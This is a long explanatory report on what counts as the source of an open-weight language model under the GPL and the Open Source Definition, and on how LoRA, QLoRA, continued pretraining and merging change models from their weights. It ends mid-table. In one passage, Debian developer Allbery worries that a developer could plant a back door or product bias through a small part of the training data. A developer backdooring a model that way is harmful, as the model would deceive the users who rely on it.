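# Open-weight language models: what counts as the source of a model, and how far open weights prevent vendor lock-in

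## What a released language model consists of

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is, which lets it write one word at a time. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. Models with published weights are called open-weight or, more loosely, open source. Many in the free-software world object to the term "open source" here because most of these developers do not release the training text or the training code.

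The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the files as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Does a firm that downloads GLM-5.2 have the source of the model? For ordinary software, this question is usually easy to answer. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a file that a machine can run. Someone who has only the compiled file can run the program but will struggle to change it.

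The free-software and open-source movements both hold that users should have four freedoms: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without their changes. The Open Source Initiative (2026), in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, adds that nobody should have to ask the rights holder for permission first. A licence can give that permission, but people also need the right materials to study and modify a program, which is why both movements have rules about what counts as source.

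The firm may also have a more commercial worry about vendor lock-in, which means depending on one supplier because leaving would be too expensive or would mean losing too much. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of a closed model's customers, who have to use the provider's infrastructure and pay its fees. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists escape from lock-in among the main reasons people give for wanting open AI.

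Each step in making a language model produces an artefact, a file or set of files that the developer can publish or hold back. A firm that adopts the model gets only the artefacts that the developer publishes.

### From raw text to a base model

Few developers show the whole path to a finished model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2's November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, calls this path the "model flow", which includes every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency.

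Building a language model starts with raw data. In the technical report *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the web portion of their models' data from 252.6 billion documents in 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult sites, text in languages other than English, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced the number to 12.8 billion, removing near-copies to 9.8 billion, and cutting passages that recurred across pages to 9.7 billion, less than 4% of the original total.

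The team then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and added academic PDFs, program code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia. To choose the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to the results, and picked the mixture it predicted would do best. The cleaned pool contained 137 billion tokens of code (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the final mix contained 409 billion, so the model trained on the same code about three times. Web pages fell from 8.1 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion.

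"The training data" can mean the raw crawl, the filtered pool of about 9 trillion tokens, or the mix of 5.9 trillion tokens on which the developer trained the model. The code that processes the data from one stage to the next is a separate artefact. Ai2 published the pool, the mix and the code. The release is still slightly incomplete, because the published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

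Before training, the developer also needs a tokenizer, which is a vocabulary and a small program that together split text into tokens, give each token a number, and turn numbers back into text. The weights have to be used with the tokenizer from training, because in another tokenizer the same number would stand for a different piece of text. Ai2 describes Olmo 3 as fully open, but the model's tokenizer originated at OpenAI, which is best known for closed models. Ai2 derived it from OpenAI's cl100k for Olmo 3's predecessor.

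Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The weights start out as random numbers. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability p to the token that in fact comes next, and the training code computes a loss, −log p, which is large when that probability was low. The code then nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the loss. In its simplest form the update is

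w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is a weight, L is the average loss over a batch of text, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used batches of about 8 million tokens, which works out at more than 600,000 updates. They raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006, let it fall along a curve, and stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, short of the full 5.9 trillion. It would be hard to work out choices like these from the finished weights. They are the training settings, and they belong with the training code as artefacts in their own right.

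This took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. The period from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model was 56 days, which comes to about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is roughly the cost of applying a recipe the team had already worked out on smaller models, and it excludes the research behind the recipe.

During training, the code regularly saves a copy of the weights, called an intermediate checkpoint. If these are released, researchers can use them to find out when a given ability appears, or continue training from any one of them. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, announced five small models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights together with 1,707 checkpoints, most of them saved 1,000 steps apart.

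Pretraining produces a base model, which is designed mainly to continue text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as an exam paper would. The line between a base model and the later models trained from it is blurry. Ai2 followed its main pretraining run with two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each, the first weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering and the second towards long documents. Ai2 calls the result a base model, although the first of these stages already contained some instructions and worked reasoning.

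### From a base model to a running service

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, starting from its weights. When the original developer does this to turn a base model into an assistant, it is usually called post-training. Olmo 3 went through three rounds of post-training, first on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally with rewards for answers that passed a check. Each round had its own data, and Ai2 published all of it.

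One base model can have several descendants. Ai2 used the same Olmo 3 base to make a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Training also has no natural end. After the first release, Ai2 ran the last round for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The French company Mistral gave its trillion-weight Large 4 three weeks of extra training before publishing it in October 2026, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Outsiders who have the weights can fine-tune too, often with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

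Most people mean the final weights when they say "the model", and sometimes developers release only those. For example, Alibaba published the finished 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 but, according to Ettinger and colleagues, not its base model. Anyone who wants to post-train that model differently has to start from the finished assistant.

Final weights are also large. At 16 bits per number, 32 billion weights fill about 64 gigabytes and a trillion fill about 2,000. Quantisation shrinks them by rounding each weight to a coarser scale. At 4 bits, the same two models take roughly 16 and 500 gigabytes. The rounding discards detail that can't be restored from the smaller file, and it can change what the model writes. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, 2026) count quantisation, along with differences in hardware and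 software versions, as a substantial source of results that other researchers cannot reproduce. Two companies that host the same open model may therefore serve slightly different versions of it.

Weights need inference code to run. The code loads the weights, arranges them according to the model's architecture (the plan of which numbers multiply which), and computes the probabilities of the next token. It then uses one of several methods to pick a token from those probabilities. Always picking the most likely token is now rare, and the choice of method has a large effect on the generated text.

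A chatbot adds other software to the model. Vendors put a hidden system prompt before the user's message, filter inputs and outputs, and connect the model to web search and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface and other software. Basdevant and colleagues also include the layers underneath, such as chips, drivers and compilers. A firm that downloads weights gets none of the surrounding system, and must build what it needs or pay a host to do so.

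### Three kinds of release

Developers can publish almost any subset of these artefacts, but most releases come close to one of three patterns.

| Kind of release | Current example | What the user receives | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable only through a vendor's service | Claude (Anthropic) | The model's output, through an app or a programming interface | Every artefact |
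| Open-weight | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, June 2026) | Final weights, tokenizer, architecture and inference code; sometimes also a base model or quantised weights | As a rule, the training data, data-processing code, training code and intermediate checkpoints |
| Fully open | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (Ai2, December 2025) | Everything in the row above, the base model included, plus the filtered data and training mixes, data-processing code, training code and settings, intermediate checkpoints and post-training data | Little of substance |

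The open-weight row uses Michaelov and colleagues' definition, which requires more than the weights. A model released without its tokenizer, or without enough code to run it on any input, would not qualify.

Bengio and colleagues use a finer scale with seven levels. Four of them fall within the table's first row, ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use to services that let customers fine-tune a model without having its weights. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data, between the table's second and third rows.

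Far more well-known models fall in the second row than in the third. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Fully open models, such as the Olmicro family that Ai2 released days ago, tend to be smaller and to come from non-profits, universities and public consortia.

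The table leaves out licences, which vary independently of the files. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 puts hardly any conditions on the firm. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also open-weight, but its licence requires companies selling access to the model to reach a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, under a licence that requires a security review above a threshold of $10 billion. Lambert does not count such custom licences as open-source licences, and notes that courts have yet to test many of these terms. A very large firm that upgraded from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 would get the same kinds of file with narrower rights over them.

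## The source-code test in the GPL and the open-source definitions

The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone run, change, sell and share a program released under it. Anyone who distributes copies must keep the same terms and, unlike under the MIT licence on GLM-5.2, must offer the source code. The Free Software Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for users' control over their software, writes the GPL, and the Linux kernel is probably the best-known program under it. This arrangement, known as copyleft, needs a definition of source that a reluctant distributor can't get around.

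### The wording of the test

Section 3 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License*, version 2 (1991), defines a work's source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". For an executable program, complete source code includes every module the program contains, the associated interface definition files, and the scripts that control compilation and installation. It leaves out whatever normally comes with the main components of the operating system, such as the kernel or the compiler.

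The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) keeps the definition in section 1 and adds a definition of "object code" as "any non-source form of a work". Most programmers use the term for the output of a compiler. An earlier draft had "version" instead of "form". The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that "version" could suggest a different work based on the original, while "form" suggests one of several representations of the same work. People often shorten the test to "preferred form of modification", which no longer refers to a form of the work. A contributor to Debian's packaging scripts removed the phrase from them for that reason.

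Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, adopted the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG) as part of its "social contract" (Debian, 1997). Point 2 of the DFSG requires a program to include source code and to allow distribution in source as well as compiled form, but it does not define source code. Bruce Perens, who drafted the guidelines, later removed the references to Debian to create the Open Source Definition (OSD), which also gained a test for what counts as source code. An early copy of *The Open Source Definition* in the magazine *Linux Gazette* already includes this test.

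Point 2 of the current text, in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), requires source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". It also rules out deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a preprocessor or translator. Debian's own guidelines lack such a test, so its developers have borrowed the GPL's. In a mailing-list message on AI models, Debian developer Russ Allbery describes the preferred-form test as one "that we take from the GPL".

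### What the test was meant to prevent

A distributor can appear to comply with the GPL while giving nothing away by releasing code that compiles but that nobody can read. The Free Software Foundation's *Rationale for 1st discussion draft* (2006) explains that GPLv3 defines object code broadly partly to prevent this, and that the definition also covers bytecode, a partly translated form that some languages run directly. More broadly, the Foundation wrote in 2007 that a binary without source can deny users the effective freedom to change a program, and that the source requirement lets them rebuild a working binary from source they may have altered.

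The Open Source Initiative gives a slightly different reason. It wants programs to be easy to change so that they can evolve. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, about its later definition of open-source AI, adds that point 2 gives everyone the same ability as the original developers to fork a program, which means taking the code and developing it in their own direction.

Suppose a payroll program, written in the language C, sets a tax rate at 0.19. The compiled file, or binary, holds machine instructions but no comments and few of the original names. Someone with a hex editor, a tool for changing a file byte by byte, could find the eight bytes that store 0.19 and overwrite them. Adding a second tax band would be much harder, because it means fitting new instructions into a file whose parts refer to one another by position. Both changes take a minute in the C file, so the C file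 is the source.

The example also shows why the test requires the preferred form for modification, not just any modifiable form. In *What is source code?*, Francesco Poli rejects the looser definition as useless. With a hex editor and enough patience, a person can make any change to a binary, so every form of every work would pass.

Now suppose the payroll program reads formulas that its users type in. It needs a parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. Programmers often write only a grammar, a short list of rules, and use a tool such as Bison to generate the parser. The result is a C file of a thousand lines or more, much of it tables of numbers. Hardly anyone would fix the parser by editing that file, because it is easier to change the grammar and run Bison again. So the grammar is the source, and the generated C file is object code in GPLv3's sense, even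 though it must be compiled before a machine can run it. The OSD's ban on translator output leads to the same result.

Obfuscated code is an easier case. If an author publishes code with the comments removed and the names scrambled but keeps a readable copy, the author plainly prefers the readable copy.

The test also applies to things other than programs. A designer draws the payroll program's logo in a layered file, with the lettering, shadow and background on separate layers, and exports a flat image from it. Correcting a letter takes seconds in the layered file but requires careful repainting in the flat image, so the layered file is the source. If the designer deletes the layered file, then on Poli's view the flat image becomes the source, since nobody can prefer a form that no longer exists. If the designer keeps the layered file but refuses to share it, the source is secret and the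 image isn't free.

Poli also argues that the source of a photograph of a cat is the picture itself, in whichever file format people prefer to edit, even though the cat would be more useful for making the photograph again from scratch. This distinction between modifying a work and re-creating it matters a good deal for language models, where both sides of the argument say it supports them.

### Object code and Corresponding Source

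GPLv3 classes every form of a work as either source code or object code. Under section 6, anyone who conveys object code (passes copies to others) must also supply its "Corresponding Source". They can put it on a disk with the product, offer it for download at no further charge, or make a written offer to supply it that stays valid for at least three years.

Corresponding Source is all the source code that someone needs to generate, install and run the object code and to modify the work. For the payroll program that includes

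- the C files, the grammar, and the layered file behind the logo;
- the scripts that build and install the program;
- the source of any library that the program was specifically designed to require, such as a tax library written to work closely with it.

The GPL's source requirement does not cover System Libraries, which are roughly libraries that normally come packaged with an operating system or compiler and serve only to let the program work with it or to provide a standard interface. It also excludes general-purpose tools and generally available free programs that the developer used unmodified and that are not part of the work. The payroll firm therefore does not have to supply the compiler or Bison. It also does not have to supply anything that users can regenerate automatically from the rest of the source, such as the generated parser.

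The Free Software Foundation deliberately widened the library exception. Some people had read version 2 as forbidding, for instance, distributing the GCC compiler linked with a non-free C library from a larger non-free system. The foundation thought such a rule would hurt free software more than proprietary software.

GPLv3 also distinguishes source code from other things a user might need. Some devices run a modified program only if it carries a cryptographic signature, and early drafts of the license included the necessary keys in Corresponding Source. After critics objected to treating keys as source code, the Free Software Foundation moved the requirement to section 6 as a separate duty that covers consumer products and items for the home.

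Section 1 says that the Corresponding Source for a work already in source form is "that same work", and this matters more for models than all of these exceptions. The foundation reasoned that anyone may modify source code by deleting any part of it, so a person who distributes source never has to provide more than what they distribute. Free source code doesn't have to be a whole working program.

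Suppose a developer releases a model under GPLv3 and a second company passes on copies. If the weights are source, the second company owes its customers only the weights. By the foundation's logic, it could probably leave out the inference code too. If the weights are object code, the company also owes the source code that generated them. For a model like Olmo 3, that would mean the training data, the code that processed it, the training code and settings, and the data from each round of post-training. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the final pretraining mix alone is more than 20 terabytes, over 300 times the size of the 32-billion-weight model.

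The exceptions would shorten the list slightly. They would remove a general-purpose library such as PyTorch, which many developers use for training, if the developer left it unmodified. Scripts that the developer wrote for the model would stay on the list. The Open Source Initiative draws a similar line for its AI definition, but for a different reason. It argues that compilers are standardised, so the OSD never required them to be open, whereas training code is not standardised.

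The test can also treat some weights as source and others as object code. Automatic rounding produces a quantised 4-bit file from 16-bit weights, much as the flat logo comes from the layered file. If developers prefer to modify the 16-bit weights, even someone who considers weights to be source would have good reason to call the 4-bit file object code and ask for the 16-bit version.

This report discusses later how the GPL would bind people who distribute real models, few of whom use it. The OSD can be read in the same two ways, and it decides whether developers may fairly call a release open source, which many more of them care about.

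### Whose preference counts

The GPL does not say who must prefer the form. The OSD mentions "a programmer", which is not much better. People who argue about models have read the word "preferred" in at least four ways:

- **modifiers' practice**: source is the form that people who change the work in fact use;
- **upstream's practice**: source is the form that the original developer, whom programmers call upstream, uses;
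- **every kind of change**: source is a form that allows all the changes someone might want to make;
- **audit**: source must allow those changes and must also let a reader see how the work was made.

All four tests give the same answer for a well-commented C file but different answers for the programs below. Each entry shows whether the file that users receive counts as source.

| What users receive | Modifiers' practice | Upstream's practice | Every kind of change | Audit |
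|---|---|---|---|---|
| The binary of a game. The studio keeps the code, and fans make their changes by patching the binary | Yes | No | No | No |
| A small binary that its only developer has always maintained by patching it directly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An encryption program in C, edited by hand, with a table of constants whose origin nobody has explained | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An advantage of relying on modifiers' practice is that anyone can check it. Poli holds that the preference that counts is that of the person who last modified the version in question, since actually changing a work is much stronger evidence than saying how one would change it. This approach also handles works that change form well. If someone translates a Pascal program into C++ and keeps editing the C++, the C++ code is the source of the new version.

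Fans patch the game's binary because the studio gave them nothing else, so their habits reflect their options more than their preferences. Poli avoids this problem by adding that a form the maintainer uses but withholds is still the real source. This repair is sensible, but it brings the reading very close to upstream's practice. Anyone who argues from what fine-tuners do with open-weight models needs a similar repair, because most of them have never had the option of working from the training data.

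The Free Software Foundation itself adopts the **upstream's practice** reading. Its *What is Free Software?* defines the source of a developer's version as whatever form that developer changes to develop the program. According to the page, a free licence does not turn a binary into source unless the developer always maintains the program by patching that binary and has no real source for it. This exception is recent and was not on the page in April 2024.

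This reading easily explains the C file, the grammar, the obfuscated code and the layered logo, and it fits the purpose of stopping distributors from keeping the useful form to themselves. Of the four readings, it seems the best account of the GPL's definition.

The test is harder to apply when upstream no longer has the form it once used. For example, a company might lose the C code of an old program and patch the binary from then on. Poli would call the binary the source because it is the best form that still exists. The foundation's word "always" suggests a stricter answer, although the foundation may not have had this case in mind.

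Upstream may also use more than one form. A contributor to the forum thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* points out that builders of AI models repeatedly filter and clean their data in different ways and compare the resulting models. Ai2 did much the same with its tiny trial models, then changed the finished Olmo 3 base model by training it further from its weights. So upstream's practice, which settles nearly every software case, gives support to both the data and the weights as the source of a language model. Poli's rule is that when people prefer two forms equally, either one can count as the source, but people disagree about whether the data and the weights are equally preferred.

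Debian developer Mo Zhou judges models by whether users can make every kind of change to them. Zhou accepts that fine-tuning with LoRA usually needs neither the training data nor the training software, but argues that the model file alone is not enough for users who want to change the tokenizer, the architecture or the length of text that the model can handle. Treating fine-tuning as the only modification that counts would shut out the minority who understand models best. Allbery more briefly makes the same distinction between weights that suffice for some modifications and weights that suffice for all.

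Similarly, nearly everyone who customises a web browser does so through its settings and extensions, but nobody considers the settings file the browser's source.

Taken literally, though, the standard is too easy to meet, because even a binary can be modified with Poli's hex editor. The standard has to require that every kind of change be possible with reasonable effort, which makes it a matter of degree. It also gives an odd result for a program whose developer has always patched the binary directly. No better form of that program exists, so it would have no source.

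**Audit** departs furthest from the wording. Allbery wants source code to be transparent as well as modifiable, so that people and their tools can work out how the software was built and what choices went into it. In the encryption program, for example, a programmer can change any number in the table but can't tell whether the author picked the numbers to make the encryption easy to break. Allbery similarly fears that a model's developer could use a small part of the training data to plant a back door or a bias towards its own products.

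The GPL's definition gives this reading little support because it concerns only "making modifications", and Allbery presents the reading as a personal and "expansive" definition. Its support comes from the freedom to study a program, which the Free Software Foundation says also requires access to source code.

Allbery also disagrees with Poli about lost material. For Poli, a form that nobody has any longer can't be the source. Allbery would not accept the weights as source even if upstream had never kept the training data, because source should mean more than a "theoretically even footing with upstream". On Allbery's view, a model whose developer had thrown the data away would not be free software, even if the developer published everything it had left, under any licence.

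## Changing a model from its weights: fine-tuning and LoRA

Someone with a model's weights can change its behaviour by training it further. They need examples of the behaviour they want, general-purpose training software and enough GPU memory, but not the developer's training data or training code. Fine-tuning methods differ mostly in how many parameters they train, and so how much memory they need.

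### Full fine-tuning

Suppose an insurance company wants Ai2's 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to answer claims letters in the company's style. It collects a few thousand old letters and the replies its staff sent. The training code gives the model a letter and its reply, computes the loss for each token of the reply, and updates the weights by the same rule as in pretraining, but usually with a much lower learning rate, because large steps could wipe out abilities the model already has.

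Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the company ends up with a complete new model, which takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If another department wants a different style, its model takes another 64 gigabytes.

Training also takes far more memory than running the model. Most training code uses Adam, a refinement of the basic update rule that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (the ∂L/∂w in the rule) and one of the gradient's square. Storing the weight, the gradient and both averages at 32 bits each takes 16 bytes per weight, or 512 gigabytes for Olmo 3, plus room for intermediate results. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that training usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model.

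### LoRA step by step

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes a model in a much simpler way than its billions of weights would allow.

A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices, which are grids of numbers. To process a token, a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W and passes on the result, h = Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many numbers as W itself. LoRA builds ΔW out of two much smaller matrices:

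1. Freeze W, so that training can't alter it.
2. Add a matrix A with r rows and a matrix B with r columns, shaped so that the product BA has the same dimensions as W. The number r is the rank.
3. Fill A with small random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before.
4. Train on the new examples, computing h = Wx + (α/r)BAx and updating only A and B.

LoRA multiplies the addition BA by α/r, where α is a constant and r is the rank, so α = 32 at rank 16 doubles the effect of BA. Hu and colleagues divided by r to avoid retuning the other settings each time they changed the rank. Thinking Machines used α = 32 and found that the best learning rate did stay roughly the same across ranks.

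A 4096 by 4096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. At rank r, LoRA trains r × (inputs + outputs) numbers, while the full matrix has inputs × outputs, so the saving grows with the size of the matrix.

Training fewer numbers limits what LoRA can change. Every row of BA is a blend of the same 16 rows of A, so adding BA can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions, compared with up to 4,096 for a full ΔW. Raising the rank loosens this limit, and as Hu and colleagues point out, LoRA at full rank has roughly the freedom of full fine-tuning. But at that point LoRA no longer reduces the number of values to train, because A and B together hold twice as many as W.

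LoRA also saves some arithmetic. For an N by N matrix, a full fine-tuning pass takes about 3N² multiplications: N² to compute the output, N² to carry the error signal back through the matrix, and N² to compute the gradient of W. LoRA skips the last N² and adds about 6Nr for its own two matrices. With N = 4096 and r = 16, LoRA takes 33.9 million multiplications, slightly more than two thirds of the 50.3 million for full fine-tuning.

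Hu and colleagues worked out the savings for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020. LoRA cut the memory used in training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Applied at rank 4 to two matrices in each layer, it cut the file for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take 354 gigabytes, including the shared base, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

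### QLoRA: training on top of a compressed model

With LoRA, most of the remaining memory goes to the frozen weights, W. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks them to 4 bits each. Ordinary training doesn't work well on 4-bit weights, because a typical update is far smaller than the gap between adjacent permitted values, so rounding would erase it. Under LoRA this doesn't matter, because W never changes. The code expands each block of W to 16 bits as needed, computes the output, and passes the gradient through to A and B, which stay at higher precision.

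"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" introduces NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 permitted values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The paper uses NF4 to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory.

The table compares the three methods for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. It assumes rank 16 on all seven large matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, and leaves out the memory for intermediate results, which depends on how long the examples are and how many the code processes at once.

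| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers trained | 32 billion | 134 million | 134 million |
| Training memory | 512 GB | 66 GB | 18 GB |
| New file for each version, at 16 bits | 64 GB | 0.27 GB | 0.27 GB |

Full fine-tuning of this model needs a server with several data-centre GPUs. QLoRA can fine-tune it on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory if the training examples are short. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, describes a developer who similarly avoided a memory limit by using 4-bit models that fitted on a single card.

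### Merging the adapter or shipping it alone

After training, the insurance company has an adapter, the small file that contains A and B. It can merge the adapter into the model by computing W + (α/r)BA once for each matrix and saving the results. The merged model has the same size and shape as the original, runs just as fast, and can be used without knowing that LoRA was involved. Hu and colleagues note that the company can subtract the added term and merge a different adapter.

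The company can also keep the adapter as a separate file. One server can then hold a single copy of the base model in memory and use many adapters with it, perhaps one for each customer. An adapter works only with the exact base model it was trained on, so switching to another model adds the cost of training new adapters.

Merging can be fiddly. For *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained rank-32 adapters on a 9-billion-weight model through Tinker, Thinking Machines' commercial fine-tuning service. Tinker adapts three parts of one kind of layer separately, but the downloadable model stores them as rows of a single matrix, so the researchers had to add each BA to the right rows. The merged models behaved like the unmerged ones.

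Merging into 4-bit weights is riskier, because rounding the sum to 4 bits can discard much of what the adapter learned. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) merged the adapters of its 1-billion and 3-billion-weight models after each training stage, but for a quantised 8-billion-weight model it trained one adapter throughout and never merged it.

Debian's developers disagree about whether training an adapter modifies the model. Aigars Mahinovs argues that people who adapt a model to their own company prefer to work from the finished weights. Allbery replies that adapting a model this way is more like calling a software library without changing it. The comparison fits a separate adapter quite well, since the base model's file doesn't change. It seems weaker for full fine-tuning, which changes every weight.

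### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they trained 0.8 million numbers in a model called RoBERTa-large and scored 89.0 on average, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning of all 355 million. The models were small and the tasks were mostly short classification, so these results don't show how well LoRA works when a model has a lot to learn.

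Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested harder cases in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs or about 20 billion tokens of plain text. At the ranks people usually choose, LoRA learned substantially less than full fine-tuning, but it also did less damage to the models' performance on general tests outside the new subject. Full fine-tuning made changes with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's, so LoRA's starting hypothesis did not hold well for these tasks.

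In 2025 Thinking Machines studied when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Its team trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. They searched for the best learning rate in every case, so a badly chosen setting is less likely to explain the results. They measured loss rather than test scores. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Lower-rank runs fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank.

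LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did. It also had to cover the MLP layers, which hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, and many later researchers copied them. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA did worse than MLP-only LoRA even with the same number of trained parameters, about 0.25 billion. LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's with very large batches of examples, and raising the rank did not help.

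The 2024 and 2025 results are easier to reconcile if an adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts typical text at about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 0.70 billion parameters, so it could hold roughly 1.4 billion bits. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens carry perhaps 20 billion bits, while a company's few thousand letters carry a few million. The estimate is rough, since a model can learn a subject without memorising every text about it. Capacity alone doesn't explain why LoRA also fell short on the question-and-answer data in 2024, though the choice of layers and learning rates may account for some of that.

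Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the code rewards good attempts, needs even less capacity. In one mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. The experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, there are 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-1 adapter on the same Llama model has 3 million parameters.

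Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so independent confirmation is useful. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeats the experiments on the 4-billion-weight Qwen 3 and confirms both that LoRA matches full fine-tuning and that its best learning rate is ten times higher. But its supervised runs used only 6,400 examples, and LoRA should do well on a dataset that small.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* reports that an adapter trained on repeated solutions to the same problems can lose its reasoning gains when someone later trains the model on something else. It found little harm when the adapters were merged and the later training used full fine-tuning. This suggests that how an upstream adapter was trained may matter to anyone who fine-tunes the model further, even if the model works well when they receive it.

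### Continued pretraining and model merging

A company that wants its model to know a new language or technical field will usually need much more text than the insurance company, which wanted to change how its model writes. It can use continued pretraining, which resumes pretraining from the published weights on plain documents instead of questions and answers. The code computes the loss on every token. Developers usually start from a base model and may then repeat the post-training.

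Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama 2 to improve its Japanese. Working from the weights, without Meta's training data, they added Japanese characters to the vocabulary and trained on a large collection of Japanese web pages. The model's Japanese scores kept rising as they added text, up to 100 billion tokens. That is under 2% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main mix, but far more than a small adapter can learn, so groups who do this usually train all the weights.

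Model merging goes to the other extreme and needs no training. It shares a name with merging an adapter into its base but combines whole models. Suppose one group has fine-tuned a base model W₀ on medical questions to get W₁, and another has fine-tuned the same base on German to get W₂. Someone with both files can compute

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to keep. If both are one half, this is simply the average of the two models. The result is often a model with some of each ability. The method generally works only for models with a common ancestor, because a weight in one position does a similar job in both. It can run on an ordinary computer in minutes, and it uses nothing but weights.

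Unlike most of the other methods in this section, model merging has no equivalent that works on the training data. Someone could pool two datasets and train again, but that would be a different and much more expensive operation.

### What people do with released models

Hugging Face lets people who upload a model label it as a fine-tune, adapter, quantisation or merge of another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site. They recorded 191,072 direct links from a parent model to a fine-tune. In 40,922 of these, about a fifth, the parent was also a fine-tune of another model. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Merges were much rarer than the other kinds of change.

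One of their examples is the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model with 146 recorded descendants. Its 18 direct children were five fine-tunes and 13 quantisations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children, and the rest of the tree grew from those two. So most of the people in the tree were changing weights from another user, several steps removed from IBM's original file.

*hf derivatives monthly*, an undated dataset on the same site, breaks down the descendants of the 20 organisations that have the most descendants. The figures below are for five large developers of language models. Shares do not always add up to 100%, because of rounding and a small "other" category.

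| Original developer | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
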